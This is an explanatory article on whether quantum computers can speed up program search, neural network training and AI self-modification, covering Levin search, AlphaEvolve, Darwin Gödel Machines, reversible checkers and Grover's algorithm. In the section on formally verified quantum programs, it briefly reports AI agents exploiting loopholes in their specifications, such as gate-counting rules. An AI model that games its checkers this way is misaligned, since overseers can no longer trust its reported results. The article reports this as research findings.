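# Can quantum computing speed up the search for better programs and models?

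## Background: searching for programs, and what a quantum computer does

A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, such as those of single atoms or superconducting circuits, and processes it with operations that ordinary ("classical") computers lack. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, quantum algorithms take far fewer steps than the best known classical algorithms. Program search means looking through candidate programs, or candidate settings of a model's weights, for one that passes a test or scores well. AI developers do this when they train a model, generate code automatically or let an AI system rewrite its own code. There are usually far too many candidates to try one by one, which raises the question of whether a quantum computer could find a good one sooner.

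### Training, synthesis and self-modification as search

Every such search needs a set of candidates and a checker, a procedure that takes one candidate and returns either a pass/fail result or a score. In program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs that meet a specification, each candidate is a program, and the checker runs tests on it or verifies a proof about it.

In neural network training, the candidate is one setting of the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, and the checker computes the average error on the training data. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Training algorithms use the slope of the error to choose each next setting, so they try only a vanishingly small fraction of them. In self-modification, the candidate is a new version of the system's own code, and the checker determines whether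 the system keeps it. A 10-kilobyte block of code can take 2^80,000 forms.

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts short lists and has written twenty tests, each pairing a list with its sorted form. The candidates are all strings of n bits, read as programs in some fixed language, so there are N = 2^n of them. The checker runs a candidate on each test input and passes it if every output is right. It also limits the number of steps, because some candidates would otherwise run forever. If K candidates pass, finding one by picking candidates at random takes about N/K tries.

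For n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, and a computer that checks a million per second checks them all in 13 days. For n = 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text, the same computer needs about 36,500 years.

A program can pass the tests without being correct, for example by just storing the twenty answers. Such a program needs enough bits to hold them, so a search that favours short programs is less likely to return it.

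### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that builds in this preference for short programs and does not require knowing the right program's length or running time in advance. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces it with a simpler case. Someone who has two algorithms for a problem and doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and take the first answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all programs at once. Because there are infinitely many, it cannot give them equal shares of the computing time, so it gives a program of length l the fraction 2^(-l).

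An ordinary computer can imitate this parallel run in rounds, as the pseudocode in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) does:

1. Set a time limit T to 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length l, for each l up to log₂ T, for at most T × 2^(-l) steps.
3. Check the outputs, and stop if one is a solution.
4. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

The programs must form a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^(-l) then add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so one round takes at most T steps. Suppose a program of length l needs t steps to produce its solution and have it checked. It finishes in the first round where T × 2^(-l) is at least t, which means T is at least 2^l × t. Because T doubles each round, it is less than twice that value when the program finishes, and all the earlier rounds together take fewer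 steps than the last one. The total is therefore less than 4 × 2^l × t steps. For the parallel version, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound as 2^l × t, also including checking time.

Levin search thus finds a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps after roughly a billion steps, and a 40-bit program with the same running time after roughly 10^15. In the sorting example, all candidates have the same length n, so they get equal shares of the time, and Levin search becomes plain enumeration, which takes about 2^n × t steps. It is faster only when a shorter program also solves the problem.

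Adding one bit to a program's length increases the bound as much as doubling its running time. The time needed to check a candidate also counts against it. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explicitly includes testing time in each program's allowance, and Hutter notes that the method is effective only where a fast checker exists.

The factor 2^l makes Levin search impractical. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) gives the example of a solution about 400 bits long, which would take on the order of 2^400 times its own running time to find. Hutter's algorithm removes this factor by searching for proofs that some program computes the required function within a stated time, and running the fastest program proved so far. It finishes within about 5 times that program's time bound plus a constant, but the constant grows exponentially, as 2 to the power of the proof's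 length.

The share 2^(-l) is one way to assign a probability P to each program, and with any other assignment the search takes time proportional to t/P. Özkural's remedy was to raise the probability of code that had solved earlier problems, which makes later problems faster to solve. Özkural's system solved six toy problems in 245 seconds with these updates and in 7,150 seconds without them. When it had to find a program for the fourth power of a number, it reused a squaring function and ran 272 times faster. The principle also applies to much larger systems.

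### Program search with language models

A language model trained on large amounts of code in effect assigns much better probabilities to programs. If it writes a passing program with probability P, a search needs about 1/P attempts, and for many ordinary tasks P is large enough that a few attempts are enough. Harder tasks need a loop in which the model edits earlier attempts and a checker selects among the results.

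AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It keeps a database of programs with their scores. In each cycle it draws a parent program and a few others as inspiration, and prompts a language model with them to propose a change to the code. It then applies the change, runs the user's evaluation code, and stores the child program with its score. To save checking time, it runs easy tests first and harder ones only on candidates that do well. FunSearch, its predecessor, used millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from stronger ones. Because it needs fewer samples, it can spend around 100 compute-hours checking a single candidate.

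AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of its kind, which had stood for 56 years, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google also uses it on its own infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones and a circuit now built into the company's next AI chips. Google put the system on general sale to cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026).

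The number of model samples understates how much searching takes place. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "search mode" in which the evolving programs are themselves search procedures. Each call to the language model takes a lot of compute, but the resulting program can examine many mathematical objects using little compute and no further calls to the model.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to the searcher's own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, but it relies on test results instead of proofs. It begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each iteration, an agent from the archive studies its own failures and edits its own code, and the edited version joins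 the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays fixed. Keeping weaker agents proved useful, since the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, descended from two versions that scored below their parents.

Successors have changed how the search allocates its effort. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to extend based on the results of all that agent's descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the editing agent more evidence, such as a comparison with another agent's attempt at the same task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the iteration count for SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent.

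| System | New candidates | Checking | Score before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 15 iterations | 50 SWE-bench tasks | 17% to 53% | *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 agents | 10 tasks each, then 60 and 200 for the better ones | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 24 agents | 200 single-task runs in total | 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Liu and colleagues |

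*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) surveys these results and shows that the language models and task subsets differ, so the scores do not rank the methods. These searches succeed after trying tens of candidates from an astronomically large space, and most of the work lies in producing and checking each one. A single Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Any quantum method has to compete with searches like these, which are much harder to beat than plain enumeration.

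A search improves whatever its checker measures, which may differ from what its users want. Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel versions on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, and then tested the resulting agents on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The Huxley agent had risen from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot but fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel agent improved on both, reaching 93.2% on Polyglot and 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro. The subsets were small, so the Huxley agent's drop may be noise, but its large gain on Polyglot did not carry over to the harder tasks.

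More recent systems let the models control more of the search. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides what to try next, and a separate verifier only scores the results. Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places in the same line of work as the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit their own editing procedure. TTT-Discover adjusts the model's weights to the problem during the search, so training and program search become one process. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with AlphaEvolve on this point.

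Proof checkers have widened the range of programs a search can cover. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs too large for any present computer to test. The agents had to prove that the programs were correct, and what resources they used, in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. One resulting program computes the arcsine function with less than 1/290 of the resources previously needed. Some agents still exploited loopholes in the specifications, such as the way one counted gates, and the researchers had to revise them.

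A reliable checker does not make good candidates more common, though. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs and uses Lean to check them. It solved 9 of 353 mathematical problems and 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, according to Infobae's *AlphaProof Nexus, la nueva IA capaz de resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026).

### What a quantum computer does

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two amplitudes, one for each outcome. An amplitude is a number whose squared size is the probability of seeing that outcome when someone measures the qubit. A qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2 gives 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Physicists call such a combination of 0 and 1 a superposition. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel.

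The Hadamard gate, a basic quantum operation, shows the effect. It turns a definite 0 into the amplitudes (1/√2, 1/√2) and a definite 1 into (1/√2, −1/√2). Applying it once to a 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is applied twice before measuring, there are two routes to the outcome 1, with amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of 1/2 each, which add up to 1, so the result is certainly 0. Tossing an ordinary coin a second time could never restore certainty. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and quantum algorithms use it to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other.

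The state of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. In the sorting example, applying a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits creates a superposition of all N = 2^n candidate programs, each with amplitude 1/√N. A quantum version of the checker, applied once to this superposition, then attaches a verdict to every program. Measuring the qubits at this point would return only one random program and its verdict, so this single step does not reveal which of the programs pass.

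Measuring the result returns only one program with its verdict, and each program has probability 1/N. The chance of getting one that passes is therefore K/N, the same as picking a program at random and testing it on a classical computer. Measuring again gives the same answer, because the first measurement destroys the superposition. The programmer cannot copy the state beforehand either, because quantum mechanics does not allow copying an arbitrary unknown state. To get another result, the programmer has to prepare the superposition and run the checker again.

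A quantum computer gains an advantage only if interference changes the amplitudes before the measurement. The states (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2) give the same 50–50 result when measured directly. One more Hadamard gate before the measurement makes their difference in sign measurable, because the first state then always gives 0 and the second always gives 1. With 2^n amplitudes, it is hard to find a sequence of gates that does this without knowing the answer in advance, and how well it can work depends on the problem.

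### Speedups and complexity classes

Researchers often compare algorithms by the number of queries they make, where a query is one use of the checker or one read of the input. This count leaves out all other computing time. A quadratic speedup reduces a task from about N steps on a classical computer to about √N on a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm achieves this for search with any checker. For 60-bit programs, it reduces the number of queries from about 10^18 to about 10^9. The number of queries still grows exponentially, as 2^(n/2) for programs of n bits, so with the same number of queries a quantum computer can search programs at most twice as long as a classical computer can.

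With an exponential speedup, the number of steps grows exponentially with the problem size n on a classical computer but only polynomially on a quantum computer, for instance as n³. For n = 60, that would be 216,000 steps.

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input size. P contains the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time. BPP also lets the computer make random choices and err with probability at most 1/3, which repetition can make as small as desired. BQP is defined like BPP, but for a quantum computer. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a classical computer can check quickly.

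The question "does some n-bit program pass these tests?" is in NP if the checker runs in polynomial time, because a passing program serves as a proof that can be checked quickly. If the checker can be any polynomial-time procedure, the question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for answering it would give one for every problem in NP.

P lies inside BPP, and BPP lies inside BQP, because a quantum computer can simulate classical logic and coin tosses. Both BQP and NP lie inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. BQP is in PSPACE because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one in polynomial memory by adding up the contributions to an amplitude one path at a time, though this may take exponential time.

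These inclusions leave open whether BQP contains NP, though complexity theorists generally expect that it does not. They also leave open whether BQP is larger than BPP. Proving that it is would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which is notoriously hard to do. So when researchers claim an exponential speedup in running time, they are usually comparing a quantum algorithm with the best known classical one. But mathematicians have proved that quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer queries for certain problems.

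Classical algorithms can improve too. Shirobokov and colleagues cite two October 2026 results, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about n true-or-false variables, takes time exponential in n. The new algorithm runs in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. This is not polynomial time, so it does not show that P = NP.

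When an algorithm can inspect the checker's code, 2^n may overestimate the classical running time. How much inspection helps program search depends on the checker's size, because the usual translation into 3-SAT adds roughly one variable for each of the checker's logical operations. A checker that runs twenty tests has far more than n operations. If only one program passes, a classical algorithm that can run the checker but not inspect its code still needs on the order of 2^n queries.

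## Stating the search so that a quantum computer can run it

A quantum search runs the checker on a superposition of candidates, so the checker has to be a quantum circuit, which is a fixed sequence of gates acting on qubits. Ordinary code does not translate directly into such a circuit because it overwrites memory, jumps between instructions and stops at unpredictable times.

### Reversible checkers

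Every quantum gate is reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. An AND gate is not reversible, because it outputs 0 for three different inputs. Yuan, Villanyi and Carbin (2023) show in *Quantum Control Machine* what would go wrong if a quantum computer had irreversible gates. Suppose a gate sent two different states, with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2, to the same state. The amplitudes would cancel, and every possible outcome would have probability zero.

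The usual remedy is to keep the input, so that the circuit produces the pair (x, f(x)) rather than f(x) alone. The Toffoli gate does this for AND. It acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the 0. Because AND and NOT together can express any logical function, Toffoli and NOT gates can run any checker that ends within a fixed number of steps, as long as there is a fresh qubit for each intermediate result.

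Those intermediate results can spoil the search. If a qubit starts at 0, two Hadamard gates in a row return it to 0, because the two routes to the outcome 1 cancel. Yuan and colleagues consider a second qubit that copies the value of the first between the two gates. The routes now end in different states of the pair, so they no longer cancel, and measuring the first qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, even if nobody measures the copy. The two qubits are entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be described as a state of one combined with a state of the other. A scratch qubit that still holds information about the candidate destroys interference in the same way.

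Simply erasing the scratch qubits would be irreversible. The circuit has to undo the work that filled them, a procedure called uncomputation:

1. Run the checker forwards until one qubit holds the verdict.
2. Flip the sign of the amplitude if the verdict is a pass.
3. Run the gates of step 1 backwards, which returns the verdict and all scratch qubits to 0.

In the sorting example, one query changes the amplitude of each passing program from 1/√N to −1/√N and leaves the other amplitudes unchanged. The search algorithm then turns this difference in sign into a difference in probability.

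### The cost in time and memory

Uncomputation doubles the number of gates, but memory is usually the harder problem. An ordinary program that runs for T steps may need only S bits of memory because it overwrites them as it runs. The simplest reversible version, which Charles Bennett described in 1973, records the whole history of the computation. It takes time proportional to T but, according to *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, uses a great deal of memory.

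Bennett later found a method that stores only a few checkpoints. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, by Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, explains it as a recursion. To get from one checkpoint to a later one, the computer computes the state at the midpoint, uses it to compute the endpoint, and then repeats the first half to remove the midpoint from memory. This takes three half-length runs, where an ordinary computer needs two. Each half is computed the same way, so a computation of 2^k segments takes 3^k segment runs. For 1,024 segments, that is 59,049 runs with about 11 checkpoints in memory. Keeping every checkpoint would take only about 2,000 runs, but the computer would have to store 1,024 checkpoints.

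Buhrman and colleagues combine this with a third method, which needs almost no extra memory but takes exponential time. The number k of checkpoint levels sets the balance between the two.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | proportional to T | grows with T |
| Checkpoints | S × T^1.58 | S × log T |
| Combination with k levels | S × 3^k × 2^O(T/2^k) | proportional to k × S |
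| Almost no extra memory | exponential in T | about S |

For a checker that takes a million steps, T^1.58 is about 3,000 times T. Quantum search through 60-bit programs cuts the number of queries by a factor of about a billion, which far exceeds this overhead, but for 20-bit programs the factor is only about 1,000, so the overhead would cancel the gain. Bennett's method can also run in time close to proportional to T, but with a larger constant factor.

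### Programs that may not halt

A quantum checker's sequence of gates is fixed before the run begins, so the step limit that stops endless programs is part of the circuit. Programs that finish early have to idle until the limit. Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that a loop whose number of repetitions depends on data in superposition works correctly only if a known classical number bounds the repetitions. All branches must also end at the same instruction, or the position in the code would reveal something about the candidate.

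Every query therefore takes as long as its slowest branch. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, but the average random program crashes or stops after 20. Classical enumeration then takes an average of 20 steps per candidate, while the quantum checker takes 1,000 steps forwards and 1,000 backwards per query, which is 100 times as many. Checking partway through whether the programs have halted does not help, because the measurement would leave only the programs that had halted or only those that had not.

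A limit that is too low misses slow programs. The searcher can start with a low limit and double it after each failed search, as in Levin search, but a failed search never shows whether a higher limit would have succeeded.

Existing software needs careful translation before it can serve as a quantum checker. In *Assembly to Quantum Compiler*, Haverly, Rahimi and Novotny (2026) map the instructions of ARM processors to quantum circuits. They unroll each loop into repeated copies of its code and turn branches into gates that act only when a condition holds. They found no translation for a jump to an address held in a register. Their version of the instruction that stores a register in memory measures the qubits, which ends the superposition. A program that uses this instruction can therefore give the right answer when inputs are run one at a time but be useless as a quantum checker, which needs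 the superposition to survive.

### A toy interpreter

When the candidates are programs, the checker has to contain an interpreter that can run any of them. *Estimating Algorithmic Information Using Quantum Computing for Genomics Applications* (Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels, 2021) presents one for a tiny Turing machine. The machine has two internal states and a head positioned over one cell of its tape. The tape is a ring of 12 cells, which hold 0 or 1 and all start as 0. A program is a table with four rows, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each row has three bits, for the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A program is therefore 12 bits long, so there are 4,096 possible programs. Each runs for 12 steps.

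Suppose the test is that the tape must end as 010101010101. Sarkar and colleagues ran all 4,096 programs on a classical computer, and 128 of them produced this pattern.

A rough gate count for the quantum version follows from a standard construction, in which a NOT gate with k controlling qubits takes 2k − 3 Toffoli gates. One step of the machine then needs the following:

| Stage | Gates needed | Toffoli gates |
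|---|---|---|
| Read the symbol under the head | 12 gates with 5 controls | 84 |
| Look up the matching row | 12 gates with 3 controls | 36 |
| Write the new symbol | 12 gates with 5 controls | 84 |
| Move the head | add or subtract 1 on a ring of 12 | about 50 |

That is about 250 Toffoli gates per step and 3,000 for all 12 steps. Comparing the tape with the target adds a few dozen, and running everything backwards brings the total for one query to about 6,000 gates. The program and the tape take 12 qubits each, and the head position takes 4. The other qubits hold the machine's state, the symbols it reads and writes, its history and scratch values. Sarkar and colleagues put the total at over 54 qubits.

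Reading and writing account for two thirds of the gates. The head may be over a different cell in each branch, so the circuit needs gates for all 12 cells at every read or write. With a memory of a million cells, each access would take a million gates or more, while an ordinary computer can access a cell in one step.

In *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*, Reeves, Sopkin and Searles (2026) worked out how many qubits and gates a quantum computer would need to run a few lines of real Java code. The video game Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and the code tests whether a candidate seed would put a shipwreck where a player has seen one. There are 2^32 candidates. Their first circuit needed 467 qubits and about 2 million two-qubit gates. They then redesigned the arithmetic around constants known in advance, which reduced this to 275 qubits and 48,896 gates.

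They had first considered searching for complete game maps, but gave this up after trying a toy dungeon generator, because the circuit would have had to hold the growing map, the remaining options and the validation results in superposition, and then uncompute them all. In a program search, the test inputs and expected outputs are known constants, so the same kind of saving applies to them, but the interpreter has to stay general because the program differs from branch to branch.

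### Tests and training losses as checkers

In program synthesis, the checker runs the interpreter on each test. Reeves and colleagues compare two ways to combine several conditions. For the twenty sorting tests, the circuit could keep the working memory of every test until it has marked the candidate. This takes 40 runs, 20 forwards and 20 backwards, but needs twenty times the memory of one test. Or it could uncompute each test immediately and keep only the one-bit verdict. This takes 80 runs, because the circuit has to repeat every test to clear the verdicts at the end. The quantum circuit runs all twenty tests on every candidate, whereas a classical checker can stop at the first failure, which for random programs is nearly always on the first test.

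In neural network training, the checker computes the loss, which is the average error over the dataset, and passes the candidate if the loss is below some threshold. This is ordinary arithmetic, so a reversible version exists, but it is very large. Holding one candidate with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion qubits. With a million training examples and one multiplication per weight and example, a query takes 10^15 multiplications to compute the loss and as many again to reverse the computation. At roughly 250 Toffoli gates per multiplication, that is about 5 × 10^17 gates, before counting those needed to load the data.

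Checking a candidate takes even more computing resources if it is a training recipe or a network design, because the checker then has to train a model. Training overwrites the weights at every update, but a reversible circuit must be able to recover the old ones. For about a million updates of the same model, Bennett's checkpoints would need about 340 billion qubits, and the circuit would perform about 3,300 times as many updates as ordinary training.

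### The Gödel machine

A system that modifies its own code can judge a change by proof or by experiment. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a system, the Gödel machine, that accepts only changes it has proved useful. Its initial software consists of a program that works on the machine's tasks and a proof searcher. The machine also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, the resources each operation uses and the utility function, a formula for what it should maximise.

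The proof searcher runs programs that write proofs, and divides time among them much as Levin search does. These programs can change a proof only through six fixed instructions, which add axioms, apply rules of logic and so on, so a proof can never contain an invalid step. Each program may also produce a piece of code called the switchprog. The searcher stops when it has proved a "target theorem", which states that running the switchprog at a given time yields higher expected utility than continuing as before. The machine then runs the switchprog, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

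Schmidhuber proves that such a change is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for a better change. "Continuing as before" includes continuing to search, so a proof of the target theorem already accounts for any better change that the searcher might find later. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* noted that the design, then still recent, had no practical implementation.

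A proof checker is well suited to a quantum circuit because it is short, deterministic and needs no outside input. Hutter estimates that checking a proof of l bits takes on the order of l² steps, or about a million for a 1,000-bit proof. But there are up to 2^(l+1) proofs of at most l bits, and a quantum search would need roughly the square root of that number of checks, which is still about 2^500 for l = 1,000. A Gödel machine can also add observations of its current memory and inputs to a proof as new theorems. A quantum search would have to use a fixed copy of these observations, made before the search began.

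### Checkers that depend on the outside world

Most self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, judge a change by trying it out. To test a superposition of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, a quantum computer would have to run the language model, the agents' code and the software they repair in one reversible circuit. If the circuit instead sent requests to an ordinary server, those requests would carry information about the agent being tested. That would amount to a measurement and collapse the superposition to one random agent and its score, with no gain over classical testing.

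Laboratory experiments and user tests fail for the same reason. A robot that mixes chemicals according to the candidate's instructions leaves a different mixture for each candidate, and a user who reads an answer remembers it. Uncomputation would have to reverse the chemical reaction, or the changes in the user's brain, for every particle involved. Ignoring the mixture or the memory does not help, because discarding a qubit has the same effect as measuring it.

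Developers could replace the experiment or the user with a simulation written as a circuit. The search would then find candidates that do well in the simulation, including any that do well only because of its errors, and each query would require running the full simulation forwards and backwards. The checker can use results of past experiments as fixed data, but those results don't directly measure untried candidates.

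### What stays uncomputable

Classical computers can compute every function that quantum computers can, because they can simulate any quantum circuit, even if slowly. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) shows that simulating t quantum steps can take memory that grows only as t/√(log t), which is slower than the number of steps.

The halting problem therefore stays unsolvable. Solving it would require a program H that determines, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If H existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes any program's code as input, stops if H predicts that the program would run forever on its own code, and runs forever if H predicts that it would stop. When D runs on its own code, H's prediction is wrong, so H cannot exist. A quantum version of H cannot exist either,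 because a classical computer could simulate it, which would give a classical H.

The same limit applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It gives each string the probability that a random program outputs it, which is the sum of 2^(-l) over all programs that output the string, where l is the program's length. Calculating this exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce the string. Running more programs for longer only raises a lower bound on this probability. A version with a fixed time limit is computable, and Sarkar and colleagues designed their interpreter to estimate it. They expect a quadratic speedup for counting the programs that produce a given string, but none for reconstructing the whole distribution, because each measurement returns only one sample.

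One argument that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence rests on these limits. It starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which growing computing power lets AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass humans. Classical computers are limited in what they can compute at all and in what they can compute efficiently, and according to the argument, quantum computers would have to overcome both limits. Overcoming the first would require hypercomputation, which means computing functions that no Turing machine can. Proposals for hypercomputation rely on something infinite, such as unlimited precision or memory, but physics limits how much information a finite device can hold and how fast it can process it. Measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, and researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

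The claims about computability are sound, but superintelligence need not require hypercomputation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and humans cannot solve the halting problem either. Bostrom would call a system that did the work of the best researchers a thousand times faster a speed superintelligence, even if it computed nothing uncomputable. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding does involve uncomputable processes, though there is little evidence for this. Even if Penrose were right, a quantum computer could not carry out those processes, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum computer.

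The part about efficiency is also too weak to support the conclusion, because it does not rule out smaller speedups, or large ones on special problems. Either could help an AI system that spends most of its time on computable searches, if the speedup outweighs the overhead of running the checker as a quantum circuit.

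## Searching without guidance: the square-root speedup and its limit

A quantum checker can flip the sign of every passing program's amplitude, but measuring at that point does not reveal the sign. Lov Grover's 1996 paper *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* showed how to turn the sign into a difference in probability. The method uses only the checker's results for the candidates, so it works with any checker.

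### Grover's algorithm as a rotation

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits that start at 0, so that all N = 2^n programs have amplitude 1/√N.
2. Run the checker, which flips the sign of each passing program's amplitude.
3. Apply a Hadamard gate to every qubit, flip the sign of every string except the all-zero one, and apply the Hadamard gates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then measure.

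Papers usually call step 2 the oracle and step 3 diffusion, as the survey *Quantum Optimization for Software Engineering* (2025) does. Step 3 replaces each amplitude a by 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. After step 2, the amplitudes of the passing programs are far below the average, so step 3 raises them far above it. Step 3 doesn't require knowing which programs pass.

Throughout the search, all passing programs share one amplitude and all failing programs share another, so two numbers describe the whole state. In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka uses this to treat each round as a rotation in a plane. The horizontal axis stands for an equal mixture of the failing programs and the vertical axis for an equal mixture of the passing ones. The state is an arrow of length 1, and the square of its height is the probability of measuring a passing program.

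If K programs pass, the arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where sin²θ = K/N. Suppose that it has reached some angle φ. Step 2 reverses its height, which reflects it across the horizontal axis to −φ. Step 3 reflects it across its starting direction, which takes −φ to φ + 2θ. Each round therefore turns the arrow by 2θ. After j rounds the angle is (2j + 1)θ, and the probability of success is

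sin²((2j + 1)θ).

Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996) derived this formula in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*. The best moment to measure is when the arrow is closest to vertical. When few programs pass, θ in radians is almost exactly √(K/N), so the arrow reaches that point after about (π/4)√(N/K) rounds.

With three-bit programs there are N = 8 candidates. In this example, exactly one passes. Every amplitude starts at 0.354. The first query changes the passing program's amplitude to −0.354, which lowers the average to 0.265. Step 3 then raises the passing program's amplitude to 0.884 and lowers the others to 0.177.

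| Rounds | Angle | Amplitude of the passing program | Amplitude of each other program | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7° | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 62.1° | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 103.5° | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 144.9° | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

Two classical tests would have a 25% chance of finding the program. The third quantum round lowers the chance of success because the arrow has already passed the vertical.

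For 40-bit programs with one solution, θ is about a millionth of a radian and the best number of rounds is 823,549. The probability of failure is then at most 1 in 2^40. A classical search tests half the candidates on average, or about 550 billion.

The last rounds add little to the probability of success, because the arrow hardly gains height near the vertical. Boyer and colleagues found that it is slightly better to stop after about 0.583√N rounds, when the probability of success is 84%, and start again after a failure. This takes about 0.690√N rounds on average, or 724,000 for 40-bit programs, which is 12% fewer than a full run. If even a small risk of failure matters, an exact variant of the algorithm finds a single solution with certainty in about the same number of queries as the original.

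### An unknown number of passing programs

The right number of rounds depends on K, which a programmer rarely knows. Among programs of a given length, one might pass all twenty sorting tests, or thousands might. If four pass, θ is twice as large as it is for one, so the arrow turns twice as fast. The number of rounds that suits a single solution then carries the arrow back to the horizontal. In an example from Boyer and colleagues with 2^20 candidates, 804 rounds almost surely find a solution if there is only one, but have less than a one-in-a-million chance if there are four.

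Their remedy is to choose the number of rounds at random from a growing range:

1. Set m to 1.
2. Pick a random whole number j from 0 up to, but not including, m.
3. Run j rounds, measure, and test the resulting program.
4. If it fails, multiply m by 6/5, up to a maximum of √N, and return to step 2.

Once m is large enough, the random number of rounds leaves the arrow pointing in a nearly random direction. Its squared height then averages about 1/2, and Boyer and colleagues prove that each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/4. The early attempts add few rounds to the total because the range grows geometrically. When few programs pass, the procedure takes at most about (9/4)√(N/K) rounds on average. With a thousand passing programs among 2^40, that bound is about 75,000 rounds.

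If no program passes, the procedure would run forever, so the searcher has to stop it after some multiple of √N rounds. The searcher can then conclude that nothing passes, with a small probability of being wrong. A classical search through all the candidates would give a certain answer, but it would take N tests.

A checker may also make mistakes, for example if it tests each program on randomly chosen inputs. Repeating every check until errors become negligible would multiply the number of checks by a factor that grows with log N. *Quantum Search on Bounded-Error Inputs* describes an algorithm that avoids this factor by alternating rounds that amplify apparent solutions with steps that suppress false positives. It uses the unreliable checker only on the order of √N times.

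### Finding the best score

When the checker returns a score, the aim is usually to find the candidate with the best score. *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum* (Dürr and Høyer, 1996) reduces this to a series of pass/fail searches. The algorithm picks a random candidate and uses its score as a threshold. It then searches for any candidate that scores better, using the procedure for an unknown number of solutions, and makes that candidate's score the new threshold. It repeats this search until it reaches its limit on rounds.

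The thresholds improve quickly. Each search is equally likely to return any candidate better than the current threshold, so the first threshold among the best r candidates is equally likely to be any of them. The candidate ranked r can become the threshold only if it is that first one, which has probability 1/r. Adding up these probabilities for 2^40 candidates shows that the search goes through about 28 thresholds on average to reach the best one.

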